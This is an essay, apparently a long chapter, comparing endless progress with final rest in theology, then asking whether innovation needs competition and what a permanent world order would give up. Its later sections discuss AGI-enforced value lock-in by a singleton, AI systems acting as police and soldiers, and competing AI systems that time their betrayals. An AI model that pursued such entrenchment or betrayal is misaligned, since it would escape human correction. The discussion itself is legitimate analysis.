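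Gregory replies to Origen that spiritual activity enlarges the soul's capacity for more of it. Bodily desire, by contrast, is cyclical, since a hungry person eats, has had enough and gets hungry again. In a passage reprinted in Nemo's Library's *Gregory of Nyssa* (2018), Moses constantly fills himself "to capacity" and still thirsts. Because his capacity keeps growing, he can always be full without ever having too much.

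Gregory also has to explain why the soul won't slip back. In *Moses and the Vision of God*, a translation of the central passage, he compares an unsteady person to someone who climbs a sand dune with long strides and slides down again, while a person who stands on rock can climb. He calls it a great paradox that standing still and moving forward are the same thing, but the idea makes sense if the soul's commitment to the good stays fixed while its enjoyment of the good grows.

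Gregory's proof that goodness has no limit is not very convincing. A thing can be free of its opposite and still have a highest degree. For example, someone who is completely certain of a fact has no doubt and can't become more certain. Even if God is infinite, Gregory still needs the claim that the soul's capacity always grows. He supports it mainly with what he has seen of virtue in this life, where people often get better at loving by doing it, but nobody has observed this growth for longer than a human lifetime.

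### Aquinas's rest

Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century Dominican theologian, thought that people can't be perfectly happy while they still want to find something out. In the *Summa Theologiae*, he gives the example of someone who sees an eclipse, realises that it must have a cause and keeps inquiring into what the cause is. Someone who knows only that the world has a first cause likewise keeps wondering until she sees what God is. Aquinas concludes that perfect happiness consists in seeing God's essence, and theologians call this seeing the *beatific vision*. His view conflicts with Gregory's, on which seeing God means always wanting to see more.

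Aquinas holds that the blessed see everything that they see in God at once, rather than learning about him step by step. In *Of God and His Creatures*, an English version of his *Summa contra Gentiles*, he places the soul on the border between time and eternity. It acts in time when it deals with things in time, but when it sees God, its action "partakes of eternity". The vision of the blessed is complete at every moment, like the pleasures Aristotle admired.

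Aquinas gives two reasons why the blessed won't tire of seeing God. The first, which Patheos' *Heaven. Afterlife 11* repeats, is that people never find a thing tedious while they wonder at it, and no created mind will ever understand God well enough to stop wondering. The second, a reply to Origen, is that people give up a good thing only when they want something better or when something unpleasant comes with it. Nothing is better than God, and nothing unpleasant comes with seeing him, so nobody who sees him could want to stop. Origen could object that his geometer neglected geometry without ever deciding to give it up. But people neglect one thing by attending to another, and the blessed already see other things in God.

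Aquinas's appeal to wonder seems to conflict with his claim that the blessed have nothing left to desire. If something about God always escapes them, they might want to understand it. He replies by distinguishing between seeing the whole of something and seeing it as clearly as possible. Two people can know the same theorem, one because experts accept it and the other because she can prove it. Both know the whole theorem, but the second knows it better. In the same way, the blessed all see God, and those who love him more see him more clearly, though none sees him as clearly as God sees himself. Aquinas thinks that none of them lacks anything they could desire, since each has the infinite good.

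Gregory and Aquinas both think that the blessed are full and that God is more than they can hold, but they disagree about whether being full makes the soul able to hold more. Aquinas thinks that how clearly someone sees God never changes, but that their happiness increases in one way at the resurrection. Before then, the souls of the dead see God without their bodies and want their bodies to share in their happiness. When they get their bodies back, their happiness becomes more extensive but no more intense.

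### What the pope decided in 1336

Pope John XXII caused a scandal by preaching that the souls of the dead would have to wait until the resurrection to see God. According to the encyclopedia entry *Benedictus Deus*, he retracted this view the day before he died. His successor, Benedict XII, settled the matter on 29 January 1336. In *On the Beatific Vision of God (Benedictus Deus)*, he declared that souls who need no purification, or have completed it, already see the divine essence face to face, with no creature in between, and will see it without interruption for ever.

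That rules out Origen's second fall, at least for Catholics, and is hard to reconcile with Gregory. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gregory of Nyssa* explains that he distinguished God's nature, which is beyond all creatures, from God's energies, which are present in the world. On that view, the blessed couldn't see the divine essence at all. Benedict also taught that the vision ends acts of faith and hope, whereas Gregory's Moses climbs because he hopes for more.

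But the pope was answering a question about when the vision begins. He didn't decide whether it grows clearer, whether the blessed live through one moment after another, or whether they also learn new things about the created world. A Catholic could accept the whole constitution and still believe that heaven contains some kinds of progress.

### Ascending without arriving

The New England theologian Jonathan Edwards, in *The End For Which God Created The World* (1755), described a union between God and the blessed that grows closer forever but is never complete. He pictured perfect union as a point at an infinite height, with the blessed rising towards it at a steady speed. God sees their whole infinite ascent at once, so he can aim at a perfect union even though the blessed never reach it. As with Leibniz's rising curves, the history as a whole can be the best one even though no moment in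 it is the best.

The steady speed matters because of an objection in Jonathan Hill's *In Defence of Inactivity* (2018). Hill argues that if the blessed are always getting closer to God without becoming identical with him, they must approach him more and more slowly. He compares them to Tantalus, who could never reach the fruit above his head. If they close half the remaining distance in each age, for example, less than a thousandth of the original distance is left after ten ages. They keep advancing but soon hardly change, like the world whose welfare rose quickly towards a ceiling.

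In Edwards's account, the blessed never slow down, because they have infinitely far to go. If they rise by one unit in each age, they will have risen a million units after a million ages, but the distance left will still be infinite, so it never shrinks. Someone who mainly wants to arrive may find this worse than slowing down, but someone who cares about how close her friendship with God has become has no reason to complain.

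Jewish tradition also describes an endless ascent. Blau's *Dynamism and Rest in the World to Come* quotes the Talmud (Berakhot 64a), where the third-century teacher Rav says that scholars "have no rest in this world or in the next world". Rav based this on a psalm about people who go "from strength to strength" and appear before God in Zion. Cooper admits in the Jerusalem Post that the saying sounds disheartening, since a scholar who has toiled through thick books may hope for a sense of achievement one day. In Kurzweil's *Let My People Know*, Rabbi Adin Steinsaltz applies it to righteous people generally and makes it more attractive, saying that their labour brings them new questions, which are harder than the old ones but belong to a higher world.

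This needn't mean endless progress. According to the commentary in the Steinsaltz Center's *Mo'ed Katan*, a tractate that repeats the saying, the scholars keep ascending until the final redemption, when God appears in Zion. The Talmud also credits Rav with a much stiller picture of the world to come, where nobody eats, drinks, does business or competes, and the righteous sit with crowns on their heads and enjoy the radiance of God's presence.

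### Kant's objections to both

In *Das Ende aller Dinge* ("The End of All Things", 1794), Immanuel Kant asked what people mean when they say that a dying person passes from time into eternity. He thought that if all change stopped, a person's last thought and feeling would stay the same for ever. He imagined nature "rigid and as it were petrified" (quoted by the Theopolis Institute). Such a life, he argued, would seem like annihilation to creatures who know their own existence only in time.

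Kant's objection applies to a frozen moment. It wouldn't apply to a heaven where people sang the same psalms every week, and it may not apply to Aquinas, who thinks of the beatific vision as intense activity without steps. Kant thought we can form an idea of a changeless eternity only through morality, but he didn't conclude that such a state is impossible.

Kant had once described moral life as an endless approach to perfection, and had argued for immortality partly because that approach would take forever. By 1794 he saw a difficulty. Someone who is always improving will always find her present condition bad compared with the better one ahead. She therefore faces an endless series of bad conditions and can never be content. Woo (2023), in *Why Kant's Hope Took a Historical Turn in Practical Philosophy*, suggests that this problem may be one reason Kant turned to the progress of the human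 species instead.

Kant draws his conclusion too quickly, since a condition isn't bad just because a better one will follow. A child who enjoys learning to read isn't badly off because she will read better next year. Kant is right that she can't be content if contentment means wanting nothing more, but people usually mean something less demanding by the word.

### Silverman, Griffiths and Hill

Many philosophers of religion now prefer a changing heaven. In a review of the book *Paradise Understood*, Turner (2019) reports that Eric Silverman argues the blessed can make moral, aesthetic, intellectual and personal progress without any break with traditional belief. Silverman gives two main reasons. First, Christians expect to have bodies after the resurrection, and it isn't clear that a life with a body could be good if nothing in it changed. Second, it isn't clear how beings who live in time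 could stop doing so. *Time in Heaven* (2024) makes a similar argument from the resurrection for "advancing from glory to glory" rather than a changeless moment.

But a person with a body doesn't need progress. She could eat, sing and walk in the same ways for ever. Paul Griffiths imagines such a heaven in *Decreation* (2016), where people with bodies adore God together in an endlessly repeated liturgy. He argues that a creature's last state must be one after which nothing new happens to it. Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction* lists the three possibilities he finds: annihilation, simple stasis, in which nothing changes, and repetitive stasis, in which there is change but nothing new. Creatures who live in time and space can't be completely frozen, so he settles on repetition for the blessed. He discusses Gregory's view in a chapter called "Epektasy: Denying Last Things".

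In *Theology's Umpire* (First Things), the theologian Kathryn Tanner objects that Griffiths starts from a formal definition and reaches his conclusion by elimination, when he should have started from what closeness to God means for creatures. His definition also seems too strict. If the blessed advance for ever, their advancing is itself a last state, because no other state follows it. A way of life can be final and still contain new events, as a lifelong marriage does.

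Silverman expects the novelty to last because God is infinite, so there is always more of him to know and enjoy. A reviewer of *Paradise Understood* for Reading Religion raises the worry that even in a changing heaven, people would eventually have experienced everything thousands of times. That would follow only if there were a finite number of things to experience. But Hill points out that an infinite supply doesn't make something interesting. Painting a wall would be no more worthwhile if the wall were infinitely large, and listing all the facts about what God can do might be as dull as listing all the numbers.

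Silverman's best reply is probably that knowing God is like knowing a person. Two contributors to his book, Ted Poston and Jonathan Kvanvig, describe heavenly knowledge this way, though for other purposes. After forty years, a woman may know every story her husband tells and still be glad to see him, without needing endless new facts about him. Hill grants that this comparison might provide an answer. But it doesn't clearly favour progress, because if she could be happy without learning anything new about her husband, the blessed might be happy without learning anything new about God.

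Hill defends a heaven in which nothing needs to happen. He thinks that Williams and most of his critics assume, without saying so, that people get bored unless something prevents it. In Hill's account, boredom comes from wanting one's situation to be different and seeing no way to change it. Some desires, such as the desire to win the lottery, end when they are satisfied. Others, which he calls *stability desires*, continue while they are satisfied, such as a millionaire's desire to remain a millionaire. Someone who had only stability desires, and whose situation stayed the same, could never be bored. If the blessed want only to be with God, they are in this condition, which Hill calls serenity.

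Hill admits that serenity isn't enough for happiness. A man whose only desire was to stare at a wall wouldn't be bored in front of one, but nobody would envy him. So a lot depends on whether what a person wants to keep is worth keeping, as it did for Peer and his table legs. Some readers find endless inactivity repellent, and Hill replies that endless activity sounds exhausting. If God can stop people from getting tired, he can also stop them from getting bored. That is a fair answer to anyone whose only objection is boredom, but it doesn't answer Gregory, who thinks a soul at rest would be missing some of God.

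### What still divides them

Gregory and Aquinas both believe in an infinite good, but they disagree about what a finite mind can do with it. Aquinas thinks the blessed can see God in a single act, although they never understand him completely. Similarly, a child can grasp in a moment that the counting numbers go on for ever by adding one, so in a sense she has all of them, yet mathematicians are still discovering new facts about primes. Someone could therefore accept Aquinas's account of the vision and also think that the blessed keep making discoveries within it.

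Aquinas's reply is that a person who saw God and nothing else would be so satisfied that she wouldn't want to know anything further, even if there were more to discover. The disagreement is then about whether it is always a defect to want something one doesn't have. If it is, the blessed must either have everything or stop wanting the rest, and Gregory's heaven is imperfect. But someone who has just read the first volume of a wonderful novel and has the second on her table also wants something she doesn't have, and few people would say that she would be better off not wanting it. Gregory's Moses is more like this reader than like a thirsty traveller in a desert, so Gregory has the stronger argument on this point.

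That judgement doesn't depend on God, since an unbeliever can also hold that eager desire is part of a good life, or agree with Epicurus that a person living the best life wants nothing more. Hill's serenity doesn't depend on God either, because a person could have stability desires about her garden and her friends.

On Gregory's view, each step of the soul's endless ascent brings it more of goodness itself, so the later steps are still worth taking. An unbeliever who wants endless ascent has to show this some other way. Mathematics may contain endless truths, for example, but the later ones could matter less, as Bostrom expects of discoveries in general.

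Aquinas's account of heaven doesn't readily support the ideal of a finished society, because he held that no created good, and no collection of them, could satisfy the human will. Catholic Treasury's *Life Everlasting*, a later account in his tradition, likewise holds that only God, seen face to face, can fully satisfy it. If that is true and God doesn't exist, people in a static optimum would have everything there is to have and would still want more. An unbeliever can reply that created goods are enough to satisfy human desires, as many contented people seem to show.

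Aquinas also thought that nobody can be perfectly happy if she might lose what she has. She would be afraid if she knew about the danger, and deceived if she didn't. God could remove the danger entirely, but a human society could only make the loss unlikely, however long its happiness had already lasted.

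## Whether lasting innovation needs competition

A society can make its happiness safer by ending rivalry between states, since people under one authority have no enemy who could conquer them. Wells wanted a world government that would last and keep progressing, but many economists and historians doubt that it could do both. They think people keep inventing because they have rivals, so a coordinated world would gradually stop producing anything new, even if everyone in it valued novelty.

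In *Progress and Its Enemies*, Kiesling (2024) describes an argument by the writer Virginia Postrel, who took its main idea from the economist Friedrich Hayek. Postrel argues that knowledge of what people need and what might work is scattered among millions of people, so no central office can pick the best inventions in advance. People have to try many things and drop the ones that fail.

Rivalry helps innovation in three ways. Rivals try different things, because a firm or state that only copies the leader rarely overtakes it. Their ideas survive or fail on results, whatever the rank of the person who proposed them. And no single authority can veto an idea, because an inventor whose idea is banned in one place can take it to another.

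To see how much the veto could matter, suppose each authority independently has a 90% chance of banning a certain new idea.

| Number of authorities | Chance that at least one allows the idea |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 5 | 41% |
| 10 | 65% |
| 20 | 88% |

If the authorities agree to act together, the chance falls back to 10% however many there are. (The same arithmetic lets through ideas that deserved to be banned.)

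### Europe and China

The historian Walter Scheidel argues in *Escape from Rome* (2019) that Europe became rich because nothing like the Roman Empire ever returned there. He considers this the most important precondition for modern economic growth. Rome had ruled more than 80% of Europe's people, but no later power ruled more than about 20%. In China, by contrast, new empires replaced those that fell.

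In a column for VoxEU, the economic historian Joel Mokyr describes how thinkers used these divisions. After Galileo's books were banned in Italy, people smuggled them out, and publishers printed one in Strasbourg in 1635 and another in Leiden in 1638. Spinoza's publisher in Amsterdam put "Hamburg" on a title page to mislead the censors. Rulers also competed for the best minds, so a king who persecuted his cleverest subjects could lose them to a neighbour.

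The usual contrast is between Columbus and the fleets that Ming China sent on long voyages in the early fifteenth century. Koyama (2021), in *Counterfactuals, Empires, and Institutions*, reports Scheidel's view that the Chinese voyages were "a textbook case of monopolistic decision making". The court launched them at enormous expense and ended them when its preferences changed, and no other Chinese ruler could continue them. Columbus could take his plan to Spain after the king of Portugal turned it down.

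Mokyr himself raises the objection that India and the Middle East were also split among many rulers for long periods, and Africa was even more divided, but none of these regions started an industrial revolution. He answers that Europe, though politically divided, had a common audience for ideas and inventions. Scholars across Europe read Latin, and printing and better postal services carried their books across borders. He quotes Matthew Boulton, who told James Watt in 1769 that it wasn't worth making his steam engine "for three counties only". If Mokyr is right, Europe's success depended partly on a kind of unity that a coordinated world would have plenty of.

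Timing is also a problem for Scheidel. A reviewer for Reason asks why, if having many centres of power is the key to innovation, nearly 1,300 years passed between the fall of the western empire and the Industrial Revolution. Another difficulty, which Koyama takes from the historian Tonio Andrade, is that China too was often divided and at war before 1683. Koyama finds the emphasis on fragmentation fairly persuasive, but he says nobody yet knows how much fragmentation mattered.

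China's own periods of division offer a closer comparison, because they involve the same region and much of the same culture. The economist Yasheng Huang built a database of 10,350 Chinese inventions from the fifth century BC to the nineteenth century AD. According to Jesus College, Cambridge, which hosted a talk by him, it shows that inventiveness declined after the years 220 to 580, when China was mostly divided. In the ChinaTalk interview *Autocracy and Stagnation*, Huang calls that period China's "European moment".

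However, Huang's count of 10,350 inventions gives each the same weight, so it can understate the importance of major ones such as printing. Historians usually date both printing and gunpowder to the Tang dynasty, which ruled a reunited China. Huang's explanation also involves more than political unity. According to a summary by Oxford's Department of Politics and International Relations, China lost its inventiveness as the imperial examinations made the country more uniform. If generations of ambitious young men prepared for the same examination, fewer of them may have tried different things, even if nobody blocked new ideas.

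Scheidel writes, in a passage reproduced by the Schumacher Center for a New Economics, that the European state system was less "an active driver of competitive innovation" than a way of stopping conservatives from coordinating their resistance. On this account, innovation depended more on people with new ideas having somewhere to go than on competition between states. A peaceful union might then keep most of the benefit, provided that no member could silence people in another. But this applies mainly to ideas. Koyama and Scheidel give competition between states a much larger role in explaining Europe's investment in armies, taxation and overseas exploration.

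### How much competition is best for patents

Historians can't rerun European history with more or less rivalry, but economists can compare industries. In *Competition and Innovation*, Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005) studied 311 firms in seventeen industries, all listed on the London Stock Exchange, from 1973 to 1994. They counted the firms' patents, giving more weight to those that later patents cited often. They measured competition by profit margins, because firms with strong rivals can't charge much more than their costs.

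Patenting was highest at a middling level of competition. In their preferred equation, the expected number of patents is proportional to

e^(387.46c − 204.55c²),

where c is 1 minus the average profit margin. This is largest when c = 387.46/(2 × 204.55), or about 0.947, which means a margin of 5.3%. The table shows what the equation implies at other margins.

| Average profit margin | Expected patents, compared with the peak |
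|---|---|
| 0% (perfect competition) | 56% |
| 3% | 90% |
| 5.3% | 100% |
| 8% | 86% |
| 10% | 64% |

Aghion and colleagues explain the curve by two opposite effects. When firms are level, competition leaves them little profit, so they invent to get ahead. But strong competition discourages a firm that has fallen behind, because it would take away much of what the firm could earn by catching up. As competition increases, more industries have a leader and a laggard, and the second effect starts to outweigh the first.

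Successful inventions can also reduce competition, which would distort the comparison, so Aghion and colleagues used changes that came from outside the industries, such as privatisations and the European single market. They found a similar curve. When they measured research spending instead of patents, the shape was the same, but they had far less data and the result wasn't statistically significant.

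The curve is evidence that more rivalry does not always bring more innovation. It is much weaker evidence about a world without rivals, because an industry with a 10% margin still has competing firms, and nobody can safely extrapolate from there to a single world authority.

### What Bell invented and who used it

The American telephone company AT&T and its subsidiaries, known as the Bell System, came much closer to having no rivals. In 1956 they controlled 98% of the country's long-distance telephone facilities and made over 90% of its telecommunications equipment. Yet their research arm, Bell Labs, was among the most inventive laboratories in history. Its scientists produced the transistor, the solar cell and information theory. When Bell Labs opened in 1925, nobody knew which sciences would matter for telephones, so the company paid for research in many of them.

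Bell could have made more use of these inventions. *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017) mentions a 1934 government investigation, which reported that Bell owned or controlled 9,255 patents but used only 4,225 of the inventions. In 1956, Bell settled an antitrust case by agreeing to let anyone use its existing patents for free. This opened up 7,820 patents, more than half of them mainly useful outside telecommunications.

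Over the next five years, other companies' patents cited Bell's 17% more often than they otherwise would have. The increase was 32% among start-ups and individual inventors, but only about 6% among large, old companies. In telecommunications equipment, Watzinger and colleagues found no increase at all. Bell's local telephone companies bought their equipment from Bell's own factories and refused to connect telephones made by anyone else, so a rival could copy Bell's designs for free but had no way to reach customers.

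That changed in 1984, when the government separated the local telephone companies from the rest of Bell. *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation* (Watzinger and Schnitzer, 2022) compared telecommunications with similar technologies in which Bell had not been active. After the breakup, American inventors filed 19% more telecommunications patents a year, and these covered about 9% more kinds of technology. Bell's own patenting fell by 24%, but it produced as many top inventions as before. Companies sometimes file more patents without inventing more, but spending on research rose too. Watzinger and Schnitzer found a similar effect after the breakup of Standard Oil in 1911, when oil-related patents rose by about 15%.

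So a monopoly can invent a great deal, but it may leave much of the work unused and keep out people who would have done something different with it. Bell's record also overstates what a world without rivals could do, because rivalry between states helped pay for its research. Many of Bell's patents outside telecommunications came from its work in the Second World War, and the Department of Defense later lobbied against breaking up the company.

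### A search without rival owners

Computer scientists have tested variety and selection in simulations that involve no states or companies. About fifteen years ago, researchers bred small neural networks to steer a simulated robot through a maze. A program repeatedly picked some of the networks and made altered copies of them. One version of the program picked networks whose robots had finished closest to the goal. Another ignored the goal and picked networks whose robots had finished far from earlier finishing points, which it stored in an archive.

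In a difficult maze, rewarding closeness to the goal produced a successful robot in only 3 of 40 runs. Picking networks at random succeeded in 4 runs, and rewarding novelty alone succeeded in 39. The maze had dead ends that led close to the goal, so a robot that entered one scored well and would have had to score worse before it could do better. In an easier maze, rewarding closeness and rewarding novelty both always succeeded, but rewarding novelty took only a third as many attempts.

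The researchers then removed two of the difficult maze's outer walls, so that robots could wander off into empty space. The robots now had endless new places to finish, nearly all of them useless, and rewarding novelty succeeded in only 5 of 100 runs. Rewarding closeness to the goal succeeded in 2. Peer's table legs have the same fault, and a society that rewarded novelty without considering its value might produce many new things of little worth.

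Newer systems combine variety with a test of quality. In Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025), language models propose changes to computer programs, and the system scores the results and keeps a varied set of good ones to build on. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Sakana AI and academic researchers introduced the same year, rewrites its own code and keeps an archive of earlier versions, including some that score poorly, because a later improvement may start from one of them. It raised its success rate on a software-repair test from 20% to 50%.

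The networks and programs do compete for places, but this is competition between ideas, which a world government could still allow after abolishing rival powers. These systems show that varied attempts and honest selection don't require rival owners.

The program that runs the maze search avoids the problem of the veto in a way that people can't easily copy. It can discard any network, but it loses nothing when a new network makes an old one obsolete, whereas a minister of science, or a professor whose theory is about to be replaced, usually has a reputation to protect.

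### Contests, regions and dissenters

A coordinated order could get people to try different approaches by holding contests. In 1714 the British Parliament offered up to £20,000 for a way to find longitude at sea, and the clockmaker John Harrison eventually solved the problem with his marine chronometer. But the board judging it included astronomers who favoured a rival method based on the moon, and Harrison was about eighty when Parliament paid him his last large reward. Contests need either judges with no stake in the result or a test that anyone can check, such as whether a clock still keeps accurate time after a voyage to Jamaica. New kinds of music and new ways of living have no such test, so contests for them would depend on finding impartial judges.

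Those are better suited to self-governing regions, where people can adopt a new way of life and others can see how it turns out. If ten regions decided independently, the unpopular idea in the earlier calculation would have a 65% chance of being tried. If a central government overruled nine out of ten of the trials they allowed, that chance would drop to 6.5%. Regions therefore protect new ideas only if the central government can't intervene or seldom does.

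Huang thinks China's Communist Party managed something of the kind during its reform era. It kept power to itself but tolerated a mix of uniformity and variety, and the country had both stability and rapid technological development. In his view, Xi Jinping has since ended that balance. The example suggests that variety can exist under a single ruler but may not survive the next one.

Protecting dissent helps a society choose honestly among ideas because, as Popper argued, rulers who silence criticism can't tell whether their measures work. But permission to speak isn't enough to get a new idea tried. After 1956, makers of telephone equipment had Bell's designs but still couldn't connect their own telephones to its network. An inventor in a coordinated world would need money, materials, and people free to adopt what she made. She would also need several possible funders, none of which could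 stop another from backing her.

If a coordinated order provided all this, it might do better than Europe did, because an inventor could reach the whole world at once without anyone having to smuggle her book across a border.

### What competition selects

Competition can keep producing new things without producing anything good. In a talk in December 2025, the AI researcher Beren Millidge asked what would happen to human values in a world of trillions of competing AI systems. Scott Alexander had feared that such competition would strip away everything except skill at gaining resources. Millidge doubts this. His first example is plankton, which compete fiercely in a largely uniform ocean, yet no single species has replaced the others. When one species becomes common, others evolve ways to counter it, and species with different strategies do better. Biologists call this *frequency-dependent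 selection*.

Competition can therefore preserve variety without anyone protecting it. But Millidge describes the outcome as an equilibrium in which many species with different strengths limit one another. Such a mixture could in principle last forever without producing anything new, so competition doesn't guarantee open-ended change either.

Millidge then argues that competition produced many of the values people care about. Groups that cooperate beat individuals who don't, so affection and loyalty spread, along with anger at cheats. Curiosity and play help creatures learn. He expects competing AI systems to develop similar values under certain conditions:

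- They have roughly equal power, so that a coalition can restrain any one of them.
- They can gain more by trading than by fighting.
- Cheating is possible, but others can punish it.
- They meet repeatedly and remember how others behaved.
- They can communicate well enough to make agreements.
- They can't work out exactly when cheating would pay, so they rely on general rules such as "don't steal".

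He sees several ways AI systems might fail to meet these conditions. They might read one another's minds, which would make deceit impossible and much of human morality unnecessary. They might merge instead of trading. Or they might be clever enough to calculate the best moment for every betrayal, in which case they could cooperate only until that moment.

Readers of the talk were more doubtful. One thought that evolution could have produced tool-using social animals with instincts as different from ours as a crab's leg is from a mouse's. Another pointed out that companies have reputations and make agreements, but that a world containing only companies would be dead. The second objection is hard to answer, because companies could release new products for a million years, but if nobody was there to enjoy them, the novelty would be worth no more than the proof deleted overnight by a computer.

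Selecting innovations honestly requires a standard as well as a fair test. Rivals don't choose their standard, since they keep whatever helps them win. A coordinated society could decide to keep the innovations that make lives better, but if it chose badly, it would make the same mistake everywhere.

### Who would guard the guarantees

Rivalry also has the advantage of partly maintaining itself. European rulers who stifled new ideas risked losing talented people to their neighbours. When the Habsburgs, Louis XIV and Napoleon tried to dominate the continent, other powers combined against them, and Koyama concludes that Europe's divisions became more entrenched over time. A world government that closed its independent laboratories would lose nobody to a neighbour and might never learn what it had missed.

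Suppose a government has a 1% chance each century of permanently abolishing its protections for new ideas. A single world government then has a 37% chance of still protecting new ideas after 10,000 years. With ten independent governments, each with the same risk, the chance that at least one still does is 99%.

Ten regions under one world government would do much worse than ten independent ones, because one decision at the centre could close them all. For their risks to be independent, the regions would need courts, taxes and perhaps weapons that the centre couldn't take from them. But a singleton can by definition prevent threats to its supremacy. Making the regions better able to defend themselves would make the world order less of a singleton and more like the divided Europe it was meant to improve on.

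Millidge calls a singleton a fixed point because a world that has one is unlikely to get out of it. The singleton's founders might try to use that permanence by making the protections for new ideas impossible to repeal. This would prevent anyone from abolishing the independent laboratories, but also from correcting a mistake in the rules that created them.

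## What a world order with fixed values would give up

A rule that nobody can repeal is a small case of lock-in. Rulers have often tried to make much larger things permanent, but they die, their successors disagree with them, and their neighbours invade. Some researchers think advanced AI could remove these obstacles. How much the world would lose under a permanent world order would then depend on what its founders made permanent.

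### How AI could hold values steady

In 2005 Bostrom thought it more likely than not that a singleton, a world order with one supreme decision-making agency, would eventually form. People have organised themselves into ever larger units, from hunter-gatherer bands to nation states, and he expected the trend to continue. He added that a singleton might last for ever if surveillance, mind control and other security technology let it stop every challenge from within. (A government of Earth wouldn't count as a singleton if independent space colonies were within reach.)

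Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman describe in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) how this permanence could work. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do intellectual work of every kind at least as well as people. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. The founders record their values in digital form. Computers can copy the record exactly and repair damaged copies, so it doesn't decay.
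2. They also preserve something that can interpret the record, such as AI systems that share their values or digital copies of their own minds. Anyone unsure what a rule means can ask.
3. AI systems carry out the values. They don't grow old, and other systems can compare them with stored originals and reset any that have changed.
4. AI systems also do the work of police and soldiers. If no rival has comparable power, nobody inside can rebel and nobody outside can invade.

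They conclude that such an institution could pursue its founders' aims for millions of years, and perhaps trillions.

Storing the record is easier than making sure it is understood correctly. Suppose ten planets each keep a copy. Each has a 1% chance of losing its copy in any year, and the others replace any missing copies at the end of the year. The chance that all ten lose their copies in the same year is one in 10^20, or about one in a hundred billion over a billion years. But this works only because accidents strike the planets separately. Having ten copies doesn't help if every system misunderstands the same word in the record.

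Resetting the systems to their original state also erases what they have learned, but if they keep learning, they may come to understand "freedom" or "person" differently. They will eventually have to decide whether some new sort of mind is a person, a question the founders may never have considered. A stored copy of a founder could think about it, but doing so might change the founder's mind.

The argument also assumes that people can make AGI pursue the aims they give it, that one group gets enough power to set up the institution, and that no stronger civilisation arrives from elsewhere. Holden Karnofsky, in *Weak point in "most important century"*, listed lock-in among the weakest points of his case that this century could shape the very long-term future, and called his treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy". Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman have since supplied much of the missing detail. They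 make a good case that a powerful enough group could keep its values for a very long time, but that doesn't mean any group is likely to get the chance.

### Four things founders could fix

| What the singleton fixes | What can still change | What people lose |
|---|---|---|
| The outcome | Who is alive, and what is new to each of them | New ways of living, and any chance to correct the design |
| The values | Technology, arts and institutions that serve those values | Moral discovery |
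| The procedure for revising values | Values, laws and ways of living | The power to repair a bad procedure |
| Only a ban on conquest and catastrophe | Nearly everything else | Force as a last resort, and whatever the enforcer considers too dangerous |

A singleton that fixes the outcome imposes a static optimum, or what its founders believed was one. Children would still hear old music for the first time, but nobody could change how people live, even if everyone came to regret the founders' choice.

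A world order with permanent values could still change constantly. A singleton that always valued health would keep replacing its medicines with better ones. If its permanent value were variety among good lives, as on MacAskill's Saturation View, it might have to create new forms of life for longer than the Earth has existed. People who object to lock-in only because they expect it to be monotonous may therefore be mistaken.

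People would lose the ability to find out that the founders' values were wrong. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) points out that many moral reforms came about because the people being wronged protested. Future engineers could design digital minds that enjoy servitude and never complain. If that is wrong, somebody will have to realise it without hearing complaints from the victims, and then persuade everyone else. If the fixed values had permitted the practice from the start, no argument could end it.

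Founders could avoid this by fixing only a procedure and leaving the results open, as in MacAskill's example of the US Constitutional Convention of 1787. Americans have since amended their constitution twenty-seven times and used it to govern a country very different from the one the delegates knew.

But the procedure also protected some results. It barred any amendment before 1808 that would have stopped the import of slaves, and it still bars any that would take away a state's equal vote in the Senate without that state's consent. Three-quarters of the states must ratify an amendment, so thirteen of today's fifty can block one, and the thirteen smallest have less than 5% of the population. If the fifteen slave states of 1860 had stayed in the Union and all voted against abolition, an amendment would have needed the votes of forty-five free states, and there were only eighteen. The states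 ratified the amendment that abolished slavery in 1865, after a civil war. A singleton that kept the peace and strictly enforced the procedure could have let the slave states block abolition for as long as they wanted.

A world order that banned only conquest and catastrophe would interfere least. Bostrom imagines a superintelligent machine that enforces a few background conditions and is otherwise almost undetectable in daily life. Under such a machine, one country could keep its customs for ten thousand years while its neighbour changed everything each generation. But people could no longer use force to stop a cruel government, unless the machine counted the cruelty as a catastrophe. Someone has to decide what counts as one. For example, a laboratory that studies viruses might produce a cure or a plague, and a machine that took no risks would close it.

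Of the four, this ban keeps most of what people who favour open-ended change want. A viatopia, MacAskill's waystation, would probably also need a revision procedure so that people could act on what they learned.

### Values that only want to grow

A ban that allows every peaceful way of life might still fail to keep the future open. In his talk *Can goodness compete?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes two ways competition could ruin the future. One is an arms race, where both sides would prefer smaller arsenals and so have a reason to make an agreement. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic that better technology will help people reach such agreements.

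His harder case is "locust-like" values, which aim only at growing and consuming resources as fast as possible. Even a machine that wanted only paperclips would have a reason to avoid waste, because it would want to turn the resources into paperclips later. It could make a deal with people who wanted the same resources for something else. Locusts have no later use in mind. They might burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster, and nobody could offer them anything better, because they want to burn it.

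Better values could also be a disadvantage in other ways. People who refuse to lie, who must protect frail human bodies, or who stop to think about whether they are making a mistake may lose to rivals without these burdens.

One reader replied that defence will probably be easier than attack in space, with a chance of about 80%, and estimated that ignoring locusts altogether would lose around 20% of the future's value. But easy defence protects whoever arrives first, and that could be the locusts. Suppose a careful civilisation sends out probes at half the speed of light, and locusts set off from the same place a thousand years later, travelling 1% faster. The locusts catch up after 101,000 years, about 50,500 light years from home. The careful civilisation gets much of the Milky Way, which is roughly 100,000 light years across, but the locusts arrive first almost everywhere beyond it.

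The careful civilisation could also burn a galaxy to keep up, losing one to win many. But it would face the same choice at the next galaxy, and if it always chose speed, it would live like the locusts until there were no galaxies left to reach.

Locusts might not make the world uniform. Carlsmith thinks the usual picture, in which competition leaves a single perfected strategy with no consciousness or joy in it, may be too bleak. Locusts that compete with one another have to build spaceships and solve new problems, so they would probably be highly intelligent and might be conscious. Their world could resemble an ecosystem, in which strategies keep changing and no one type takes over. Millidge is more hopeful, because he expects competition to favour curiosity and cooperation under the right conditions.

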